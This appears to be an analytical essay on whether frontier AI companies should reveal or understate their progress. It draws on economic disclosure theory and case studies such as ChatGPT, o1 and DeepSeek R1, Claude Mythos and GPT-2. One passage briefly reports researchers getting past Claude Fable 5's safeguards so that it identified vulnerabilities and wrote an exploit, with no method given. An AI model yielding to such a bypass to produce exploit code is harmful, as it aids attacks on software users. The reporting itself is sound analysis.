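Both effects can be true because a competitor's response to news depends on what it believed before. Suppose a rival could spend an extra $2 billion to go faster, and winning is worth $20 billion to it. The money is well spent if it raises the rival's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A rival that thinks the race is level might expect its chance to rise from 50% to 65%, so it spends. One that thinks it is a year behind might expect a rise from 5% to 8%, and one that thinks it is a year ahead might expect a rise from 92% to 95%, so neither would spend the money.

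Whether a leader should reveal its position depends on what its rival believes. A rival that thinks it is a year ahead will start spending if it learns that the race is close, so the leader should keep quiet. But if the rival thinks the race is level, learning that it is a year behind will make it stop spending, so the leader should announce its lead and offer some proof.

The announcement may also make rivals think winning is worth more. If they value the prize at $100 billion instead of $20 billion, the spending is worthwhile if it raises a rival's chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points. All three rivals then spend, including the one a year behind. A demonstration that a method works can have a similar effect, because rivals no longer have to worry that the whole effort will fail.

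Boasting is a risky way to discourage competitors in frontier AI, because new methods have let followers jump ahead and coming second can still be very profitable. Google, Microsoft and Meta can also pay for years of losses out of their other businesses. The forecast in Anthropic's leaked pitch deck that the leaders would soon be out of reach did not deter Musk, who announced xAI in July 2023. A boast might do more to discourage a small start-up or its potential investors.

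### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams to work on AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper described a presentation in which Google listed more than 20 products for the coming year and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April it merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind.

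This is among the industry's clearest cases of a company speeding up in response to a rival. Google responded quickly, press reports tied the response directly to ChatGPT, and the presentation suggests that Google gave up some caution for speed, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was pleased, telling The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was putting its technology into the Bing search engine.

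But Google learned from ChatGPT mainly how badly the public wanted a chatbot. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and many of them asked it questions they would otherwise have typed into Google. Google learned little about the technology, because it had shown off its own chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, and OpenAI had already published the main training method behind ChatGPT in early 2022. In the terms of the example above, Google's estimate of the prize changed much more than its estimate of the gap.

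OpenAI could hardly have kept Google from speeding up by being modest. It called ChatGPT a research preview, and less than two weeks after the launch Altman wrote that it was "incredibly limited" and that people shouldn't rely on it for anything important, but Google sped up anyway. OpenAI would have had to delay the product itself, and even then Google might have released a chatbot soon. Microsoft's plans for Bing also added to the pressure, since Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft's launch event. The episode is good evidence that a popular product accelerates rivals, but it gives little support to the idea that careful wording can prevent this.

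### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It published impressive test scores and charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more time to think. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

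DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model OpenAI later mentioned in its letter to the White House, released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1. The full version, R1, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the finished version of o1. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but its public lead lasted only a little over four months.

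DeepSeek did learn something from o1. Its paper on R1 credits OpenAI with being first to improve models by lengthening their reasoning. Alibaba also followed quickly with a reasoning model in late November, and Google with one in December. A laboratory choosing between a dozen research ideas would save a lot of time and computing power by knowing which one had worked for OpenAI.

However, 69 days is a very short time for a project started from nothing. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1. After R1 came out, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Several laboratories may have reached similar results at about the same time because their existing models were all good enough to build on. News of OpenAI's reasoning project had also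 leaked, and Reuters had written about it, under the names Q* and Strawberry, well before the launch.

OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek gained from access to OpenAI's products, which is different from gaining from an announcement. o1 probably made DeepSeek more confident and somewhat faster, but we can't tell from the record whether it saved two weeks or six months.

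OpenAI's reaction to R1 is a smaller test of the idea that leaders work harder when the gap closes. On 27 January, Altman said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days later, it launched its next small reasoning model, o3-mini. But OpenAI had already promised that model for around the end of January, so R1 may have affected Altman's statements more than the company's actions.

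### Eighteen days of export controls

A company can also attract its own government's attention by looking too capable. Anthropic released two new models on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

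The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says it then tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same exploit.

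Anthropic was arguing, in effect, that Fable had done nothing unusual. Yet in the same post, it said that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Both claims can be true, because the first is about what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable and the second is about the model without its main safeguards. But they show how a company's incentives change with the subject. Anthropic wanted customers and officials to believe that Mythos was exceptional, and also that a leak in Fable's safeguards had exposed only ordinary capabilities.

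Mythos's reputation probably contributed to the controls. Gold reports that the government feared the bypass would give Fable "Mythos-level capabilities", and it wouldn't have worried about that if it thought Mythos was mediocre. In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners because the model was so advanced, even though no bypass had been reported. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman's complaint about "the government picking the customers".

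Anthropic has since promised the government early access to any model that "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Such a promise would not require early access to a model that only matches what competitors already sell. But officials can test a model themselves, so a company would have trouble playing it down to them, and they would be much less forgiving if they caught the company trying. The controls are a better reason to be quiet in public than to mislead the government.

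### Promises that depend on being ahead

Some companies have made commitments that take effect only when a developer is ahead. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards available. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic changed this partly because it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a danger threshold, since reaching one could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

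Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and made the duty to delay depend on Anthropic's position in the race. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a company in the middle of the pack gives up its influence if it stops while the others carry on. The new rule gives Anthropic a reason to understate its lead, whereas the old policy gave it a reason to understate how dangerous its models were.

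This incentive is probably weak in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. A company that can change its promise doesn't need to misreport its lead to escape it. Anthropic has revised the document several times since February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the same year, Anthropic also had to convince investors that it was a leader.

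OpenAI's charter of April 2018 promises that if another project that cared about safety and shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help would have a reason to show how far ahead it was. If OpenAI preferred to keep competing, it would have a reason to doubt that the rival was so close or so careful. The promise gives OpenAI a motive to understate its competitors' progress, but little reason to understate its own.

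OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a motive to exaggerate its progress. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. By declaring that it had, OpenAI could have kept its most valuable technology from its largest backer. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whose company stood to lose from an early declaration, said in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone.

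OpenAI and Microsoft have since removed most of this temptation. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel verified one. Under a further amendment in April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments will continue until 2030 whatever technical progress it makes.

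### Is it right to keep quiet?

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether a responsible company should play down what it can do. In February 2023, Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, advised AI companies to avoid hype. He said that, by default, he would like to see fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. He argued that attention brings in money, and that money that arrives too quickly may go to careless companies before anyone has worked out good safety methods or regulations. He acknowledged that companies also need attention to recruit staff and raise funds.

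Karnofsky was writing less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, when Google's reaction made his worry look very reasonable. A company loses less by following his advice if its competitors follow it too, because a laboratory that stays quiet alone gives up recruits and investors while the others keep generating excitement.

Paul Christiano took nearly the opposite view in July 2023. He ran the Alignment Research Center, which was testing models for dangerous abilities, so he had a professional interest in publishing such results. He accepted that information about what language models can do will attract more investment. But he thought sharing the information reduced risk overall, because governments and companies are unlikely to take precautions against abilities they don't know about.

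Christiano also doubted that silence gains much time. If companies overlook what their models could do with a little more engineering, the unused potential builds up, and progress will be abrupt when somebody notices. Earlier investment uses up some of the easy improvements sooner and leaves less room for a sudden jump later, when the models are more dangerous. Karnofsky wants more time now, but Christiano thinks gaining it may lead to a faster and more confusing period at the end. Which of them is right depends a good deal on how long the silence would last and whether anyone would use the time to prepare.

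Christiano's argument is about telling people what a model can do, which is different from telling them how to build it. OpenAI's release of o1 suggests that the two are hard to separate completely. OpenAI published scores and charts without explaining how to build the model, and competitors still learned which direction was worth trying.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. He expected companies to use their best models internally to speed up research, widening the gap between what they had and what the public knew about. A small group of employees would then decide whether the system was safe, without the outside specialists who might spot their mistakes. A few executives or officials could also end up with enormous power before anyone else knew.

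Kokotajlo once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. By 2025 he expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway, and he thought the Chinese government would probably find out what American companies were doing even if the American public didn't. This directly challenges the case for understatement. Google in 2022 had a working chatbot, plenty of money and no great hurry, so ChatGPT could speed it up a lot. A competitor that is already spending all it can raise and using every chip it can get has much less room to speed up.

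A competitor that is short of chips might still react to learning it is behind by taking more risks, since it can cut safety testing without getting more chips. Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their models' abilities and their arguments for why those models were safe, so that outsiders could look for errors. Companies could do that without publishing their training methods, but their competitors would still find out how far behind they were.

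## What should a company say when investors and rivals hear the same statement?

A company that publishes nothing about its progress gives competitors little to act on, but it makes investors wonder why, since companies raising money usually share good news. Economists have modelled this dilemma since about 1980, mostly with salesmen, share issues and software companies in mind.

### Why silence looks like bad news

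The basic argument comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can show or hide each one but can't falsify any, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. He can also be as vague as he likes, as long as he tells the truth.

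If disclosure takes no money or effort and a buyer can tell when a salesman is holding something back, her best response is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". She assumes that he withholds only very unfavourable information. A salesman who says a car does "at least 30 miles to the gallon" would have said 40 if he could, so she assumes 30. Being vague gains him nothing, so he may as well tell her everything.

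Economists call this unravelling. For example, suppose an AI company's technical lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, and investors pay $100 billion for a 12-month lead and proportionately less for a shorter one. If every company kept quiet, investors would assume the average lead of 6 months and pay $50 billion.

A company with a 9-month lead is worth $75 billion, so it would rather prove its lead than stay silent and be valued at $50 billion. So would every other company more than 6 months ahead. Once they have all disclosed, investors know that the silent companies have leads of less than 6 months, or 3 on average, and value them at only $25 billion. Now the companies between 3 and 6 months ahead want to disclose too, which lowers the valuation of those still silent to $12.5 billion. This continues until only a company with no lead has nothing to gain by disclosing.

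Real companies keep quiet about a great deal, so some of these assumptions must be wrong for them.

### When the proof also helps a rival

A proprietary cost is the loss a company suffers when competitors act on what it discloses. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the argument in 1983. As Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, if a manager discloses news, the company is worth what investors infer from it, minus the proprietary cost. If he keeps quiet, investors learn only that the news fell below the level at which he would have disclosed it.

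Suppose that proving a lead costs the AI company in the example $20 billion, because its rivals speed up. Let t be the lead at which disclosure and silence are equally good. Silent companies then have leads between 0 and t, with an average of t/2, which gives this equation in billions of dollars:

100 × t/12 − 20 = 100 × (t/2)/12

A company with a 4.8-month lead would earn the same amount whether it announced that lead or stayed silent. Announcing it would bring in $40 billion from investors but lose $20 billion to rivals' response, leaving $20 billion. Staying silent would also earn $20 billion, because investors would value the company at the average lead among silent companies, which is 2.4 months.

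| Lead | Investors pay if it discloses | Left after rivals respond | Silence earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| 4.8 months | $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 months | $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| 9 months | $75 billion | $55 billion | $20 billion |
| 12 months | $100 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion |

The threshold for disclosing a lead rises with the cost of disclosure. When that cost is $50 billion, the threshold reaches 12 months and no company discloses. A company that stays silent then earns $50 billion, the same amount that even a company a full year ahead would have left after proving its lead.

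Being able to prove their leads makes these companies worse off on average. Investors pay an average of $50 billion whether or not anybody discloses, since they price the silent companies correctly as a group. But when disclosure costs $20 billion, three companies in five choose it, which lowers the average to $38 billion after that cost. A company with a 6-month lead would receive $50 billion if everyone kept quiet. Once the stronger companies have disclosed, it has to choose between disclosing, which leaves it with $30 billion after the cost, and staying silent, which brings $20 billion.

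The investors in Verrecchia's model also dislike uncertainty. If they took another $5 billion off the price of every silent company for this reason, the threshold in the example would fall to 3.6 months. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) treats the study of how managers use their discretion over what to reveal as a branch of accounting research.

In 1985, Ronald Dye pointed out that a company may also stay silent because it has nothing to report. If there is again no disclosure cost and one company in four has no evidence about its own lead, investors can't distinguish these companies from those hiding bad news. The companies with evidence then disclose it only if their lead is above 4 months.

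This works because the silent companies fall into two equal groups. A quarter of all companies have no evidence of their lead, which averages 6 months. Another quarter have evidence that their lead is below 4 months but don't disclose it, and their lead averages 2 months. Investors therefore assume that a silent company is 4 months ahead and pay about $33 billion for it, which is more than they would pay if they knew it was only 1 month ahead.

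Dye's point applies rather well to AI companies. A company may not know how far ahead it is, even if it has tested its own model thoroughly, because its lead depends partly on models its competitors have finished but not released.

### How rivals respond to silence and to a large lead

The worked example assumes that disclosures are truthful and that rivals do not react to silence. The second assumption is doubtful, because rivals can do the same arithmetic as investors. In the $20 billion case, a rival that hears nothing can conclude that the lead is below 4.8 months. If the rival tries hardest when a race is close, as in many of the race models, silence may make it speed up.

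The decision depends on how much more disclosure costs the company than silence does. If rivals' response to silence costs it $8 billion, disclosure costs only $12 billion more, and the threshold falls to about 2.9 months. If Kokotajlo is right that competitors will race about as hard as they can anyway, disclosure costs almost nothing extra, and nearly every company should prove its lead.

The cost of disclosing a lead may also depend on its size. A rival's board might not even discuss a 1-month lead, but a 12-month lead could prompt it to seek another $50 billion. Suppose rivals' response costs the company a fixed share of whatever investors pay. If that share is below one half, the strongest company in any silent group would keep more than half of its value by disclosing. Silence would earn it exactly half, since the group's average lead is half of its own. So every company discloses if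 the share is below one half, and none does if it is above.

A sudden jump in rivals' response changes which companies disclose their leads. Suppose disclosure still costs $20 billion for leads of up to 9 months, but $60 billion for longer leads, because they frighten competitors. Companies more than 9 months ahead now stay silent. Investors know this and value silent companies more highly, so silence also becomes attractive to companies with smaller leads. Only companies between about 8.2 and 9 months ahead disclose, and silence earns about $48 billion. Investors price a company with no lead the same as one that is a year ahead, because both are silent.

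No real response changes so abruptly, but the example shows how a few very advanced companies can provide cover for all the others. In Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, by contrast, a firm may hide both bad news and moderately good news but reveal excellent news, because excellent news is valuable enough to outweigh the damage from rivals. Whether the leader speaks therefore depends on whether that damage grows faster than the value of the lead. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies a related case, in which the cost of disclosure rises as managers know more that investors don't.

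Nobody has measured any of these drawbacks for frontier AI. Rivals responded to ChatGPT and o1, but those cases don't show whether a 10-month lead would provoke twice as strong a response as a 5-month lead.

### Claims that nobody can check

Companies often make claims without offering proof, as OpenAI's research lead did about an unreleased model in June 2026. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be verified. Unravelling doesn't work with cheap talk, because a company with no lead can make the same claim as one with a large lead.

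A second audience can sometimes make cheap talk credible. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) consider a speaker who knows which of two things is true. Two listeners each choose between two actions, and each wants to pick the one that fits the facts. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener.

Farrell and Gibbons consider how much the speaker gains or loses when each listener believes the truth rather than the opposite. If the first of two possible things is true, he gains v₁ with one listener and w₁ with the other. If the second is true, he gains v₂ and w₂. Negative amounts are losses. He can speak honestly in public as long as v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least zero. In private, he can be honest with a listener only if neither of the two amounts for that listener is negative.

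An AI company might be well ahead of its competitors or level with them. Either way, it wants investors to think it is ahead, so they can't trust what it tells them in private. If it fears that competitors will speed up, it also wants them to think it is level, so competitors can't trust its private statements either. When such a company speaks publicly, both groups hear it, so a lie that helps it with one group hurts it with the other.

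Suppose a company that is ahead of its competitors gains $30 billion from investors by saying so and loses $20 billion because competitors speed up, leaving it $10 billion better off. A company that is only level with its competitors would gain just $15 billion from the same claim, since investors would find out fairly soon. It would lose $25 billion, because it has no head start to protect it when competitors speed up. Lying would leave it $10 billion worse off, so it tells the truth. Investors can therefore believe the public claim, even though nobody can check it when it is made.

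Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works only if the rivals' response hurts a company that falsely claims a lead more than it hurts a real leader, or if the investors' money helps the false claimant less. Having two audiences who want to hear different things is not enough. If claiming a lead brought in $30 billion and cost $20 billion whether or not the lead existed, every company would claim one and nobody would believe any of them.

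The second audience can also ruin communication with the first, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose a company could speak honestly to investors in private, perhaps because its executives want a fair price. If the company cares more about misleading competitors, investors will stop believing what it says in public. Investors would learn more from a confidential meeting, as long as competitors didn't find out what was said.

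Under some conditions the company does best by revealing nothing, even if its audiences would believe what it said. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If he tells them who will get it, the other one leaves, but if he says nothing, both may stay in hope. Silence similarly lets an AI company raise money without making competitors speed up, if investors fear missing a winner and competitors are reluctant to spend money on a rumour. This wouldn't last long in a race where competitors are as afraid of missing out as investors are.

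This theory has some laboratory support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had volunteers send messages to one or more listeners. Adding a second listener changed what senders told the first one. Senders also conveyed more information in games where, according to the theory, honest talk is possible.

### When the financing itself is the message

Investors and rivals can also draw conclusions from how a company raises money. A company that expects enormous profits might prefer to borrow, since lenders receive a fixed return and shareholders keep the rest. Rivals as well as investors may therefore take a loan as a sign of confidence.

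Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, analyse a firm that knows something its investors and a rival don't. Both can see the terms on which the firm raises money, and the rival's reaction affects the firm's profits. They find that the reasonable outcomes are those that give the firm the highest expected profit, calculated before it learns whether its news is good or bad. Often, strong and weak firms finance themselves in the same way in all of these outcomes, so neither investors nor the rival learn anything from the financing.

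The worked example suggests why. Investors who pay fair prices provide the same amount on average whether or not they can identify the strong companies, so better information only moves money from the weak to the strong. But the competitor's response changes the total the companies have to share. If openness would cost each company $20 billion, they can all avoid that loss by raising funds on the same terms. This result differs from mutual discipline, in which the public statement does reveal the truth. When Gertner and colleagues' result applies, outsiders can infer little from the form of a funding round.

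### Giving away part of the secret

Sometimes a company can convince investors only by revealing part of its technology. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980) considers a firm that sells new shares to pay for an innovation. The firm can't simply explain the innovation to potential investors, because the explanation is what's valuable. In the fuller 1983 paper of the same name, the firm can show how much it knows only through signals that are directly useful to its competitors. Each disclosure raises its share price but reduces the value of the knowledge it has left.

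A laboratory with ten useful findings can show investors that it is stronger than one with four by publishing five, because the weaker laboratory doesn't have five to publish. Investors then value the stronger laboratory more highly, and it still has five findings that nobody else knows, but its competitors have learned the five it published. It should therefore publish just enough to distinguish itself. Investors find the signal convincing because the laboratory gives up something valuable, so publishing only worthless findings would persuade nobody.

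OpenAI's launch of o1 was partly a disclosure of this kind, since the scores that supported its claims also gave competitors a useful hint. The model fits Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab less well, because investors who already trust the founder don't need to see five findings.

A company can tell investors things it doesn't tell the public, and it can also disclose some subjects while withholding others. *Proprietary and nonproprietary disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's future cash flows, and uses the distinction to explain why managers disclose selectively. For instance, publishing a strong sales figure may impress investors and do little financial harm, while describing a new training method could substantially reduce future cash flows. But strong sales may also show competitors that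 the market is larger than they thought.

### Announcing products early to keep rivals out

If a company expects an announcement to make its rivals give up rather than speed up, it has a reason to announce a product long before the product is ready. The software industry calls such products "vaporware" when they arrive very late or never.

Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied 123 important software products that companies announced before launch between 1985 and 1995. They reported in 2001 that 47% arrived more than three months late. They concluded that some companies announced products early to discourage competitors from entering the market.

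Lateness alone is weak evidence of such a plan, because software is often late. The Standish Group surveyed 8,000 American software projects in 1995 and found that 84% failed to finish on time, on budget and with all their features. Most of those teams presumably weren't trying to deter rivals. Bluffing can also be expensive. Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found in 1997 that, for 101 companies that missed their launch dates, announcing the delay cut market value by an average of 5.25%.

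An early announcement can also encourage the competitor it is supposed to deter. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established firm and a possible entrant each have a private estimate of the market for a new product. Announcing the product warns the entrant that it will face competition, but also suggests that the established firm thinks the market is promising. A firm that wants to keep the market to itself may therefore do better to say nothing until launch. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007) also list unwanted competitive reactions and the consequences of broken promises among the risks of announcing early.

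Companies that will make more announcements have some reason to be honest. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, model early announcements as cheap talk by a firm that cares about its reputation, and find that such announcements can convey part of the truth about a product's quality. Investors also seem to look for evidence and commitment. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but did not react to announcements that a company could easily take back.

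*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) offers an explanation for why companies keep bluffing even when investors aren't fooled. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice good investments to make current earnings look better. Investors expect this and adjust for it correctly, but managers keep doing it because they can't change what investors expect. An AI company would face the same problem if investors took 20% off every laboratory's claims, because an honest company would lose the 20% too and look worse than it was.

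Established AI companies have less use for vaporware than software firms did in the 1990s, because their main competitors are already in the market and have large budgets. An early announcement may still persuade a customer to wait a month instead of switching to a competitor's model.

### How much can a benchmark prove?

In the models of costly disclosure, companies can prove what they say. Frontier AI companies can do this only partly, mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Before an AI model is released, investors depend on the company's own figures unless the company lets an outside evaluator run the tests.

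A score is good news, in Milgrom's sense, if it makes higher quality look more likely, whatever a person believed beforehand. Strong models must therefore be more likely than weak ones to get that score. Suppose a model with a real 6-month lead has a 60% chance of scoring above 90, and a model with no lead has a 20% chance. A score above 90 then triples the odds of a real lead, so an investor who put the chance of a lead at 50% should raise it to 75%. If the model with no lead was trained on the test questions, it might also have a 60% chance, and the investor's estimate should then stay at 50%.

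Companies can also choose which results to publish. They may run twenty benchmarks and publish the best eight, much as Milgrom's salesman shows only some of his data. A sceptical investor can assume the other twelve went badly, but only if she knows the company ran them. A company will find it hard to quietly drop a test it has always reported, because readers will notice. It can more easily omit a new benchmark that nobody expects to see.

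Even an honest benchmark score doesn't show how many months ahead of its competitors a company is. To estimate that, investors also need to know what competitors have in their laboratories, which the company itself may not know. A very high score can overstate the lead if a competitor is about to match it, or understate the lead if the benchmark is so easy that all the best models come close to full marks.

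The models also assume that investors draw sensible conclusions from what they learn. Michigan State University's *Stock market fails to predict product performance* (2017) describes a study of 208 vehicles that carmakers announced in advance between 2001 and 2014. Investors' immediate reactions correctly predicted how well the vehicles would do only 48% to 55% of the time, about the same as chance. AI investors can try models that have already been released, but they have no obvious advantage over car investors in judging unreleased ones. If they often misjudge good evidence, a company gains less by disclosing it, and the threshold rises.

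Finally, the worked example assumes that the company now needs the extra money a higher share price would bring. That fits OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 better than Google, which could pay for much of its research with advertising revenue. A company that does not need new money for a year can accept a low valuation in the meantime and keep the news from competitors. It has much more reason to speak in the months before it next sells shares.

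## When a company withholds a model, is it hiding it or advertising it?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not release it to the general public. Less than two months later, the company sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. Some people thought Anthropic was keeping a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands, while others thought it was using the restriction as very cheap advertising.

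Cases like this differ in whether the company released the model and whether it told outsiders that the model existed. Most models go on sale the day their makers announce them. Occasionally a company releases a model without saying so, as Microsoft did when it put OpenAI's GPT-4 into Bing on 7 February 2023 and did not identify it until five weeks later. The table covers models that companies held back, temporarily or permanently.

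| Model | Finished or in internal use | Existence announced | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | By February 2019 | 14 February 2019 | In stages, ending 5 November 2019 |
| LaMDA (Google) | By May 2021 | 18 May 2021 | 21 March 2023, in the chatbot Bard |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
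| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Successor with stronger safeguards, 9 June 2026 |
| Research versions of Claude (Anthropic) | By September 2026 | September 2026 | None by late November 2026 |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | September 2026 | None by late November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | By 28 September 2026 | Cancelled |

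### Three chatbots before March 2023

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated the LaMDA chatbot on stage in May 2021, though people often remember it as a secret. The following January, Google's researchers published a paper that gave its size, 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Outsiders couldn't use LaMDA, however, except through a few narrow demonstrations that Google opened to testers in August 2022.

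CNBC reported that at a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's managers said a chatbot's mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also had a commercial reason for caution, because it earned most of its money from search advertising, which a good chatbot might disrupt. Announcing LaMDA did little for Google's image, and when ChatGPT appeared, many people concluded that Google had fallen behind.

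Anthropic was quieter about its first Claude. It trained the model in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research. Specialists could read Anthropic's papers on experimental assistants of this kind, but hardly anyone outside the company had heard of Claude before early 2023.

On 8 March 2023, Anthropic said in a statement of its views on AI safety that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Frontier AI companies very rarely say they kept quiet because they were ahead. The explanation also benefited Anthropic, which could now take credit for both restraint and having been early. At about the same time, Anthropic was promising investors a far more powerful model in its pitch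 deck.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, saying it had used the time to test the model and make it safer. Meanwhile, it launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, so for more than three months, people judging OpenAI by its best-known product would have underestimated what it had built.

People expected OpenAI to release a GPT-4 eventually, and Microsoft already had access to it. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman about the rumours in January 2023, he said that people were "begging to be disappointed". This may well have been fair, because some of the rumours were absurd. But it lowered expectations of a model that turned out to be a large advance, without denying that the model existed. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it still kept the model's size, hardware and training method secret, citing both competition and safety.

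### GPT-2 and the first "too dangerous" model

OpenAI took the opposite approach in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent English. It published samples and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Newspapers covered the story eagerly. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, mockingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news.

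In August, two recent graduates of Brown University built their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 is the critics' favourite precedent, and it was certainly less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. But OpenAI had presented the delay as an experiment in careful release, and it couldn't know in advance how people would use the model. It had no product to sell when it announced the delay in February 2019, but it set up a for-profit arm in March and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July, so a reputation for alarming breakthroughs can't have been unwelcome. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

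### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February 2026, according to the documentation published with the model. Outsiders first heard of it in late March, when Fortune found a draft announcement that Anthropic had accidentally left open to the public. Anthropic had therefore kept Mythos hidden for about a month, and it formally announced the model less than two weeks after the leak.

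Anthropic said Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that software makers needed time to prepare. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Simon Willison accepted the argument that software makers needed time in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

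Mythos was more like a product with few customers than a secret experiment, because some customers could use it from the first day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes it as "a fundamentally new model class" available through Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had access in April and that Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organizations in June. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, by Anthropic's count.

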